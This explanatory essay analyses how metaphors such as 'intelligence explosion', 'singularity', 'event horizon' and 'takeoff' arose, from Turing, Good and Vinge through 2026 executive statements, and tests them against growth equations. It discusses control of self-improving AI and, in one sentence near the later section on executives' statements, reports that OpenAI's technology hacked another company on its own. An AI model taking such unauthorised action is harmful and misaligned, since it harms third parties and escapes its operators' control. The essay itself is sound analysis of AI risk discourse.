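# How physics and mathematics metaphors have shaped public and policy thinking about AI risk

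## What does a metaphor do when it describes a technology?

Writers on artificial intelligence often borrow words from physics, mathematics and flight, such as singularity, intelligence explosion, chain reaction, event horizon and takeoff. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, used two of these in June 2025, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." These words are metaphors, which describe one thing as if it were another. Since at least the 1970s, some scholars of language and policy have argued that metaphors affect how people see a problem and what they do about it.

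The term "superintelligence" comes up throughout these debates. It means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965.

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of the idea, uses the term broadly. It includes cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and everything in between, even if the improvement soon stalls.

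Training compute is the total calculation used to produce an AI model from data. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A large model takes trillions of trillions of them.

### What "explosion" carries over

In linguistics, a metaphor's target is the subject it describes, and its source is the thing whose vocabulary it borrows. In Good's phrase "intelligence explosion", the target is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, and the source is the explosion of a bomb or a room full of gas. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This resembles an explosion because both involve feedback. Heat from the burning gas makes the rest burn faster, and in Good's scenario, intelligence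 speeds up the creation of more intelligence.

Explosions have other features too, and a listener who knows about them may apply them to AI. The conclusions a metaphor invites in this way are called its entailments. "Explosion" has at least four that matter for AI, and some hold up better than others when examined.

An explosion is sudden and ends before anyone can steer it. But Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" includes no claim about speed, and it would work just as well if each generation of machines took ten years to design the next.

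An explosion also has a moment of ignition with quiet before it, but AI research shows no such obvious moment. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists partial steps spread over a decade: in 2016 researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, in 2022 they used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and by 2026 AI was helping to write the code of new AI systems.

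Good drew nearly the opposite conclusion about destruction, writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

Finally, the explosion metaphor implies that nobody gets a second try. This may well be true of AI, but for a different reason. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that if each new model were a much bigger jump than the last, society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. A conclusion suggested by a metaphor can still be true, but it needs a separate argument about AI.

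The explosion metaphor's omissions are at least as important as what it conveys. An explosion continues on its own once it starts, whereas AI development depends on many people continuing to make decisions. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, names steep industrial competition as probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025. AI development also needs chips, electricity and the supply chains behind them. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists shortage of compute, physical limits and diminishing returns on self-improvement among the objections to the intelligence explosion. The metaphor also leaves out adoption. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, has to test it, train its staff and rewrite its procedures.

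These omissions affect which remedies come to mind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions careful monitoring, a speed limit on capability gains per month, and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. These remedies make sense for a process that people run, but not for a blast already under way. The explosion metaphor has no terms for control, so both texts borrow them from vehicles. "Speed limit" comes from road traffic, and the full title of the Interconnects essay includes the phrase "brakes on an intelligence explosion".

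### Metaphors, frames and the setting of problems

Lakoff and Johnson (2003), a linguist and a philosopher, make the best-known case that people think and act through metaphors as well as talk through them. In *Metaphors we live by*, first published in 1980, they point out that English speakers describe argument as war when they talk of attacking weak points, defending a position or shooting down an objection. They argue that English speakers also behave accordingly, treating the other person as an opponent, planning a strategy and losing sight of the cooperation that arguing involves. People raised in a culture that treated argument as a dance would argue so differently that outsiders might not recognise it as arguing. A metaphor always fits only partly. English speakers talk of spending, wasting and investing time as if it were money, but they cannot get back an hour they have spent. In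 a companion article, *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) go further, arguing that each metaphor hides more than it highlights.

Lakoff and Johnson's main political example is the American energy crisis of the 1970s. President Carter called the response to it "the moral equivalent of war", which implied an enemy, targets, a chain of command, sanctions and sacrifices. Lakoff and Johnson call the metaphor "a license for policy change". Amory Lovins offered a different metaphor at the time, a choice between a "hard" path of fossil and nuclear energy and a "soft" path of renewable sources, which pointed to quite different policies. They suggest that Carter's metaphor prevailed because he had more power than Lovins. That is plausible, but it creates a problem for their theory. If powerful people can impose their metaphors, it is hard to tell how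 much of the resulting policy is due to the metaphor and how much they would have achieved whatever words they used.

Lakoff and Johnson rest their case mainly on linguistic examples, which may not show how people think. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026), which proposes a way to classify metaphors in AI policy, builds on their theory but lists many of its critics. Some want the theory tested in experiments and against large bodies of real text. Others think the standard list of metaphors leans too heavily on Western, English-speaking cultures.

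Communication research has a wider concept, the frame. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them easier to notice and remember. A full frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. In American news of the cold war, for example, a foreign civil war was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgement, and support for the other side was the remedy. A campaigner warning of an intelligence explosion might include all four by saying that humanity will lose control because machines improve themselves, that the companies are reckless, and that governments must stop them before ignition. The word "explosion" alone conveys perhaps one or two of these elements.

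Literal wording can frame an issue without a metaphor. Entman's main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that threatens 600 people. In it, 72 percent of participants chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 22 percent chose the same option when it was described as 400 people dying. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers, who have their own beliefs, and much commentary on AI metaphors overlooks this.

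Donald Schön, who worked on social policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called a metaphor generative when it carries a whole way of seeing from one field to another and so sets the problems people later try to solve (Schön, 1993). Slum housing is the standard example. Officials who see a slum as a blight or a disease try to cure it by demolishing and rebuilding, while those who see a natural community look for ways to support the people who live there. *Generative metaphor and policy-making*, from the Encyclopedia of World Problems, quotes Schön as saying that the difficulties of social policy "have more to do with problem setting than with problem solving". When experts compare the costs of two demolition plans, the more important decision, to treat the slum as something to remove, has already been made.

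Calls for "guardrails" on AI are so common that few people notice the metaphor. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, quotes Jack Stilgoe asking, about a headline that combined guardrails with a "dangerous path", why not take a different path if this one is dangerous. Guardrails keep travellers on a road, so people who ask for them have already accepted the road's direction.

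### One word, several jobs

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas that collects 55 comparisons for AI, describes a metaphor as an implied comparison between unlike things and an analogy as a comparison meant to predict or explain. Maas then uses the terms more or less interchangeably, because people seem to process both in similar ways. The distinction is still useful for judging AI policy. A proposal for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is an analogy, and a critic can examine whether inspectors could find the chips, whether they could tell what the chips were doing, and whether states would let them in. The metaphor "AI is a bomb" doesn't specify which similarities to examine.

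Data can show that a mathematical model is wrong, whereas Maas observes that a metaphor cannot quite be wrong in this way, only more or less suited to a purpose. In the simplest model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI capability grows at a rate proportional to capability raised to some power. If the power is one, growth is exponential. If it is more than one, capability in the model grows towards infinity as a definite date approaches. The essay uses "singularity" only in this mathematical sense, and its author is not sure that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to reach infinity.

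Some metaphors become technical terms and stop evoking the original image. Physicists who speak of high-energy particles do not picture anything high up. "Explosion" has partly undergone this change among people who model AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that several recent models describe gains in computing efficiency more than in intelligence, and so deal with an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". In "efficiency explosion", the word describes only the shape of a curve. But the original image can return. Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by treating the subject as one of growth rates and reinvestment, as an economist might, but a later heading refers to the minimal conditions to "spark" an intelligence explosion.

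The best-documented example of a metaphor used in several ways is "tipping point" in climate science. *Tipping Points and Climate Change* (2018) traced the phrase through 326 newspaper articles and 301 scientific ones from 2005 to 2014. The climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber had tried "switch-and-choke points" and "large scale discontinuities" before a BBC reporter picked up "tipping point" from an interview in 2004. At first scientists used the phrase mainly to warn the public. From about 2007 they also used it in research, for the point at which a small disturbance sets off a large change. From about 2011 newspapers often used it for any important change ahead, without the image of something toppling over. The study borrows the term "boundary object" for a shared expression that lets separate groups talk to each other while each understands it in its own way.

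Groups that use the same metaphor may not notice that they mean different things by it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that language that is acceptable, even useful, in a narrow research setting can mislead in public debate. A modeller may write "singularity" beside an equation, and a reader may take the word for a prophecy.

### Persuasion, agendas and vocabulary

Claims that metaphors "shape" the AI debate conflate three effects: persuading individuals, setting the agenda, and giving a group its vocabulary. The evidence for each is weaker than the literature's confident tone suggests. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) used interviews and large collections of text to study how people make sense of AI, but states that it did not measure the effects of frames. A survey by Making Science Public found no academic analysis of the metaphors used to discuss AI safety. Stone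 warns that researchers can easily mislead when they cite experiments from other fields to support claims about political language, because "frame" does not mean the same thing in every field.

A metaphor persuades someone if it changes what they believe. To show this, researchers need to randomly assign people to read the same text with or without the metaphor, then compare their answers. A survey finding that people who say "explosion" are more worried would not be enough, since worried people may prefer that word. For politics, it also matters whether the effect lasts more than a day and persists after people hear an opposing metaphor. Even a real effect can leave the majority view unchanged, as in a 2011 experiment on crime cited in Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI.

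Agenda-setting concerns which problems officials take up and which remedies they consider, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind. Entman describes the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, in which the news offered two remedies, immediate war or sanctions with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly a position anyone could defend in public. An experiment on individuals would miss this kind of effect. The evidence has to come from dated records, such as drafts, hearings and memos, which show that officials used the metaphor before the remedy was proposed and reasoned from one to the other. It also needs a comparison, ideally with a government that faced the same technology and described it differently. Otherwise an outside event, such as the release of a startling new model, could explain both the vocabulary and the law. An approach that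 worked for one technology can also fail for another. Maas reports that vivid accounts of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".

A group's vocabulary can help or hinder it. Maas gives "ethical AI" as a phrase vague enough for people with different aims to unite behind one programme. Vagueness can also make people argue when they don't disagree. Two forecasters might dispute whether takeoff will be "fast" because one takes the word to mean months and the other a decade. A researcher could check by asking both to give dates and quantities instead of using the word. They disagree about AI only if their numbers are still far apart.

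## Where did "singularity", "explosion", "event horizon" and "takeoff" come from, and who uses them now?

The oldest of these images is nuclear. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) was answering an objection to thinking machines that he credited to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's unbuilt computer in the 1840s. She held that a machine can do only what people tell it to. Turing wrote that, on this view, a machine responds briefly to an idea and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, as nuclear reactors were then called. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that fades, but in a big enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one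 idea in reply. A few were "supercritical" and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He wondered whether a machine could be supercritical too.

Turing's chain reaction takes place among the ideas in a single mind. The passage doesn't mention machines that design better machines, and nothing in it corresponds to the destruction of the atomic pile. Turing didn't think the comparison proved anything, and he classed it among his "recitations tending to produce belief".

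### Good's explosion and von Neumann's singularity

I. J. Good, a statistician in Turing's wartime codebreaking team, applied the chain reaction metaphor to machines rather than ideas. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He also doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". Turing had used the same phrase for an atomic pile, in a paper Good knew. Good may well have taken it from there, but he could also have met it in other writing about reactors in the 1950s.

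As the previous section noted, Good's 1965 argument does not depend on the speed of change, but his earlier texts show that he expected it to be fast. In 1959 he inferred from the idea of a critical size that the world would pass through "only a very short transition period" before excellent machines became plentiful. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The explosion in that essay was in science, with medicine making giant strides every month. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, Good hoped for an explosive development from specially bred human geniuses instead.

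Good therefore used "explosion" mainly to describe speed. In 1959 he gave both Utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes, depending on what the machines did. But he advised doing more AI research on ordinary computers, because early work would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. Few people who speak of an explosion today would draw the same conclusion.

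The full phrase "intelligence explosion" appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that later writers quote. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added "although the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead.

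"Singularity" came from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves especially wildly. Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

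That one sentence is the whole record, and it gives no date. Ulam used no quotation marks, so "singularity" may be his own word rather than von Neumann's. Ulam (1957) had told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that his first draft was "written in haste". The sentence doesn't mention computers or intelligence. Von Neumann's worry in those years seems to have been that technology was outgrowing the planet, not that machines would improve themselves. In *Can we survive technology* (2013), Fortune's online reprint of his 1955 essay, he argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe because it always had more territory to expand into, and that technology had now run out of room on the globe.

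### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to Good's subject, superhuman intelligence, and took the image from astrophysics. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is his January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

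In *Omni*, Vernor Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point as hard to see past as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His immediate concern was for science-fiction writers. He wrote that they could no longer extrapolate to an interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. At this stage, "singularity" referred mainly to the limit on what people could foresee, and only secondarily to the speed of change.

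Ten years later, Vinge made a full argument in a talk at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993). He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that "wakes up", a network that does, people joined closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He argued that a greater intelligence would drive faster progress, which would probably include creating still greater intelligences in still less time. He compared this with the rise of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running experiments in their heads. Machines would run these experiments even faster. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

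The argument's third step, unpredictability, doesn't follow from its second, faster progress. Faster progress can be predictable, as the improvement of computer chips was for decades. Vinge reached unpredictability by adding a plausible but separate assumption, that people would understand a much greater mind as poorly as animals understand people.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If it never arrived, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate its design, leaving the world with very powerful machines in which nothing ever woke up. People could check this forecast, unlike most later claims about the singularity.

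Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He also wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", but Ulam's account is a paraphrase and can't establish that von Neumann used the word. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but stopped short of its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

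Vinge's 1993 essay uses many other images. Writers meet "an opaque wall across the future", society slides towards an edge, and the singularity approaches like the shock wave in front of an accelerating aircraft. Near the middle, after arguing that competition makes the singularity impossible to prevent, Vinge compares it to an avalanche: "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things." People would trigger the singularity, so they would have some freedom to choose the starting conditions. Vinge seems to have changed metaphors because his main one, the black hole, could not express this freedom.

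The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. Vinge's image in *Omni* referred only to the black hole's centre. Stewart Brand, a technology writer and a founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, added the boundary in *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999). He explained the astronomy and then described events decades away as "beyond the imagined event horizon". Others may have used the term this way before him.

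Brand also asked how the metaphor affected the people who used it. They had started to speak of the near future in months and the distant future in years, and they treated anything further off as unknowable. "Haste switches from a vice to a virtue", he wrote, and reckless behaviour becomes "swift and decisive action". He based this on what he had noticed among technologists and offered no data. Some of them had already agreed on 2035 as the date of what they called the "techno-rapture". Brand nevertheless kept the word. He found the prospect frightening, and he thought one way to avoid it was to warn early and build in correctives.

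### "Takeoff", and the words' wider audience

"Takeoff" appears in September 1998 on an email list for the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical technology. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote there that enhancing human brains would have "a relatively long takeoff time", and that he expected the singularity to come from AI. A few days later, the economist Robin Hanson forwarded a reply from Vinge to the discussion. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, described three possible futures: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Neither man explained the word, which suggests that their readers already knew it and that earlier uses exist.

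Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from many small connected computers, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity. He also used "gentle" for a scenario in which humanity and its machines gradually merge into one large organism. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago.

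The economist Walt Rostow had made "take-off" famous long before. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), it means the two or three decades in which a country's growth becomes self-sustaining after long preparation. No documentary evidence links the AI term to Rostow's, though a link would not be surprising, since the meanings are close and Hanson later became known for treating AI as a question of economic growth. Vinge and Yudkowsky did not mention Rostow or economic development in these messages, and both economists and futurists could have taken the word from aircraft. In either case, "hard" and "soft" are odd adjectives for a takeoff, because they normally describe landings.

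The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought "singularity" to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used it for a period of change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly, and he dated it to 2045. He based his case on long-running exponential trends and treated the singularity as something he could forecast, whereas Vinge had emphasized that people could not predict what lay beyond it. Journalists simplified the idea further. In 2011 the *New Yorker*, as quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, explained Kurzweil's singularity as the "'Matrix' moment" when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind. By then the word could mean unpredictability, acceleration or simply a machine as clever as a person.

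Specialists reacted by separating the terms. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a shared blog whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They called this "foom", after the sound of something going up in flames. The book of the debate, by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, has chapters called "AI Go Foom" and "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". Yudkowsky later distinguished Good's intelligence explosion from "Singularity" used to mean a general acceleration of technology.

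In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom avoided "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations. He wrote instead of an intelligence explosion and of slow, moderate and fast takeoffs. The book reached well beyond philosophy, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014. People who worked on AI safety mostly gave up the word "singularity" too, and it was company executives who brought it back in 2025 and 2026.

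### From forecast to description

Turing, Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom all wrote about something that had not yet happened. Sam Altman's June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, opened by announcing that the world was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. He immediately followed this with reassurance. Things were "much less weird" than they should be, robots did not yet walk the streets, people still died of disease, and "the least-likely part of the work" was done.

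Readers disagreed about what Altman was trying to do. Fortune (2025) reported that the post had started a heated argument on social media and that new research suggested he might be right. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, called it typical of Altman to hype human-level AI and argue that OpenAI was close to it, while at the same time playing down its arrival. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle" in the title. He wrote in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that the post tried to convince people that everything would be fine, when by default it clearly would not be.

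By the summer of 2026, several of Altman's rivals were also talking about the singularity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* collected their remarks that August. Altman had said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk, who had been making the same argument since January, said, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more restrained and placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman made his remark days after OpenAI's technology had hacked another company on its own.

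Whether these statements are true depends heavily on the definition of "singularity". Axios defined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. AI was already helping to write and test new AI in 2026, so Musk and Altman had a fair case by that definition. But Axios also reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. Many news reports use the word to mean progress that has escaped human control and understanding, and the singularity had not arrived in that sense.

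In July, Altman had put the singularity in the present, but on a podcast released on 6 December 2026 he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). AI systems had become considerably stronger in between. He was talking casually, and he may have had a stricter meaning in mind the second time, since he was discussing AI that improves itself with no human help. But a physicist who announced a phase transition and then said five months later that it was about to begin would have to explain what had changed. The singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders noted, so nobody has to give such an explanation.

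The most considered of these statements came from Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded the AI company Anthropic. On 17 October 2026 he gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon", at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers that the singularity "is here", and quoted Vinge's line about discarding models. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

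To support the claim, Clark said Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Clark also said that AI systems had contributed core insights to long-standing mathematical problems, that researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and that AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely. Code volume is a poor measure of progress because longer software isn't necessarily better. The scientific examples are stronger evidence that AI is speeding up research.

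Clark concluded from them that science as a whole would speed up, after half a century in which research productivity fell while the number of researchers grew. This is an ordinary economic forecast. It relies on a model of how ideas turn into growth, whereas Vinge said people would have to discard their models. Clark kept Vinge's idea of acceleration but dropped most of the claim that the future would be unknowable. The title is harder to reconcile with the lecture, because Clark asked for foresight and restraint so that people could share the benefits of AI, and neither would be much use to someone already inside an event horizon.

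Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Exponential growth continues at a constant percentage rate, with no special date at which everything changes. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, as early as 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used the same image that month. Vinge's essay had already used it to warn people to be careful with the first push, whereas OpenAI used it to mean a large number of discoveries arriving together.

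### What speakers gain from the words

Speakers gain the most from saying that we have passed the event horizon, because if nobody can go back, there is little point in debating whether to go, and the remaining questions are about how to adapt. "Takeoff has started" has a similar effect, since an aircraft beyond a certain speed on the runway has to fly. Hassabis's foothills metaphor leaves more room for debate, because climbers in the foothills have most of the mountain ahead of them and can still turn back.

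Claims about a "singularity" sound grand and are hard to prove wrong. Amodei's "exponential" is easier to test, because anyone can plot the data and see whether growth is still exponential. It suits a speaker who wants governments and customers to plan ahead, since a plan needs a rate and a date. "Explosion" is the most useful of these words for raising an alarm. Shakeel Hashim used it in *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, a March 2026 Transformer briefing for policy readers, after finding that officials in Washington and Westminster tended to dismiss self-improving AI with jokes about killer robots in films.

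Good noticed the commercial value of a well-chosen word in the lecture where he spoke of an "explosion". He was reviewing the work of Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist who had designed an early artificial neural network, and the first contribution he listed was that Rosenblatt had "selected a good name, the 'perceptron'". The publicity had stimulated interest, including a grant of $100,000. In 1965 Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would give even a small fraction of that before seeing the machine.

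Critics now charge that executives announce a singularity because it helps them raise money. An investor who thinks AI is about to improve itself will fear being late, and will pay more for a share in whichever company seems closest. Axios reported that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, and that senior Google researchers were leaving to found another, Discovery Loop, with venture capital and Google's backing. Executives therefore have a motive, but this doesn't show that the word "singularity" brought in the money, because investors can also look at sales and at what the models do.

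Some of the speakers also use these words to warn, which somewhat weakens their own case. In the December podcast, whose hosts included Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Altman said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Sanders quoted him as saying that people would need "limits about how fast and how far that is allowed to go". Altman also wanted governments to limit how far models could surpass human intelligence, so that people could still understand and predict them. A company that only wanted to sell its product would probably not ask for such limits, although they can help a company that is already ahead. Clark called himself both a narrator of AI progress and an agent behind it, and said he was trying to be clear about his own culpability.

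The two motives can exist in one person, as people inside the companies admit. Deep Ganguli, who leads Anthropic's research on AI's effects on society, was asked about warning of AI's risks while building it. "It feels like we might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths," he said, in a remark that Transformer reprinted. Motive is therefore a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Hashim, who had no model to sell, used language as dramatic as any executive's, but he included figures that made the situation look less dramatic. He reported that OpenAI's best model at the time could solve only 8 percent of a set of research and engineering problems that had held up the company's own staff, and that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026.

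Warnings lose force when other people have already used the same terms. Hashim told policymakers that "once a takeoff starts, there will be no time left to think", but Altman had announced nine months earlier that the takeoff had started.

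## What do the words mean in physics and mathematics, and does AI progress fit them?

"Explosion", "chain reaction" and "singularity" each have a mathematical counterpart, so people can check whether AI progress fits the mathematics. The answer depends largely on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next.

### Three growth laws

Let I be the capability of AI and t the time in years. A simple growth model is

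dI/dt = k · I^(1+e)

The left side is how fast capability rises. On the right, k sets the basic pace and e sets the strength of the feedback. (Here e is an adjustable number, not the constant 2.718.) I0 is the starting capability.

If e is zero, capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, and the solution is I = I0 · exp(kt). This is exponential growth, in which capability becomes enormous but remains finite on every date.

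If e is above zero, each percentage gain comes faster than the one before. Dividing both sides by I^(1+e) and integrating gives

1/I^e = 1/I0^e − e·k·t

The right side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(e·k·I0^e). At that moment I is infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

If e is below zero, the same steps give a power law, in which capability eventually grows in proportion to a fixed power of time. Capability never stops rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

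Starting from I0 = 1 with k = 0.1 a year, the three cases look like this:

| Feedback | Solution | Value after 2 years | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.21 | 8.3 years | about 612 years |
| e = 0 | exp(0.1t) | 1.22 | 6.9 years | about 69 years |
| e = 1 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.25 | 5 years | just under 10 years |

With e = 1, the quantity takes 9.99 years to reach 1,000 and then less than four days to pass every larger number. But after two years the three curves are still almost the same, and an ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, so early data are poor evidence of which law the quantity follows.

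No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation with a finite-time singularity must stop describing the world before the date of the singularity. Exponential growth has no such date, although people often use "exponential" to mean explosive.

### Chain reactions and returns to research

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing two or three more neutrons. Some escape or get absorbed, and the rest split other nuclei. The multiplication factor is the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. With a factor of 0.9, one splitting leads to 0.9 in the next generation, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of 10 including the first. With a factor of 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone has 117. A small change in the factor, from just below 1 to just above it, decides whether the reaction dies out or grows.

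The length of a generation, not the factor, determines how long people have to react. In a bomb, a generation lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so fifty take half a microsecond. If a generation were an AI model that took six months to build, fifty would take 25 years.

Reactor operators rely on this difference whenever they raise a reactor's power. They routinely make the reactor "supercritical" by letting the factor go slightly above 1. It does not explode, because a small share of the neutrons, less than 1 percent in uranium fuel, emerge seconds late, which slows the growth enough for control rods to stop it.

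Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos had to work out whether the bomb might start a self-sustaining fusion of nitrogen nuclei and set the atmosphere alight. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of runaway AI, recounts this worry. The physicists calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they trusted the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. AI researchers have no such laws and must estimate how strongly AI progress feeds back on itself from a few years of data.

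Models of AI progress also have a threshold. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and research effort rises in step with AI's capability, progress accelerates when r is above 1, because doubling total effort more than doubles the rate of further research, and slows when r is below 1, because that rate less than doubles.

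Under these assumptions, e = 1 − 1/r. An r of 2 gives e = 0.5 and, with the starting values in the table, a singularity after 20 years. An r of two-thirds gives the slow case, e = −0.5. AI research resembles a chain reaction in having a threshold at 1, but its growth above that threshold is different. A chain reaction with a constant factor above 1 grows exponentially, whereas AI research with r above 1 would reach infinity on a definite date if nothing else limited it.

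The assumptions are strong. In practice research also needs experiments, which need chips, and people still do part of the work.

### Singularities and horizons

Ulam's 1958 term, "essential singularity", refers to a point near which a function approaches no single limit, not even infinity. The function 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks to zero, has a milder kind of singularity called a pole, as does the e = 1 case above at ten years. The function exp(1/x) has an essential singularity at zero. It is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1, and the two sides move further apart as x gets closer to zero. If x may also be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero, infinitely often, in any region around the point, however small.

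An essential singularity is therefore a good image for a future that nobody can predict, and a pole for runaway growth. Ulam mentioned both accelerating progress and the end of human affairs as people knew them, so he may have wanted both images or chosen the phrase loosely.

In general relativity, the singularity inside a black hole is where the curvature of space and time grows without limit. Most physicists think this means the theory fails there and expect a better one to replace the infinity with something finite. Vinge's remark that people would have to discard their old models is close to this meaning. Still, such a failure reflects the limits of the old model, and a better one may exist.

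A black hole's event horizon is its boundary, not its centre. Someone who fell through the horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual at that moment and would still see light coming in from outside.

People who use the event horizon as a metaphor for AI may mean that nobody can see what is coming, or that nobody can go back. Brand used it in the first sense, which puts the speaker outside the black hole, looking in. Altman's "we are past the event horizon" puts everyone inside. Either claim can be true without the other. A skydiver who has jumped, for example, cannot return to the plane but can predict the landing quite well. Altman must have meant that there was no way back, because he went on to predict what AI would do over the next few years.

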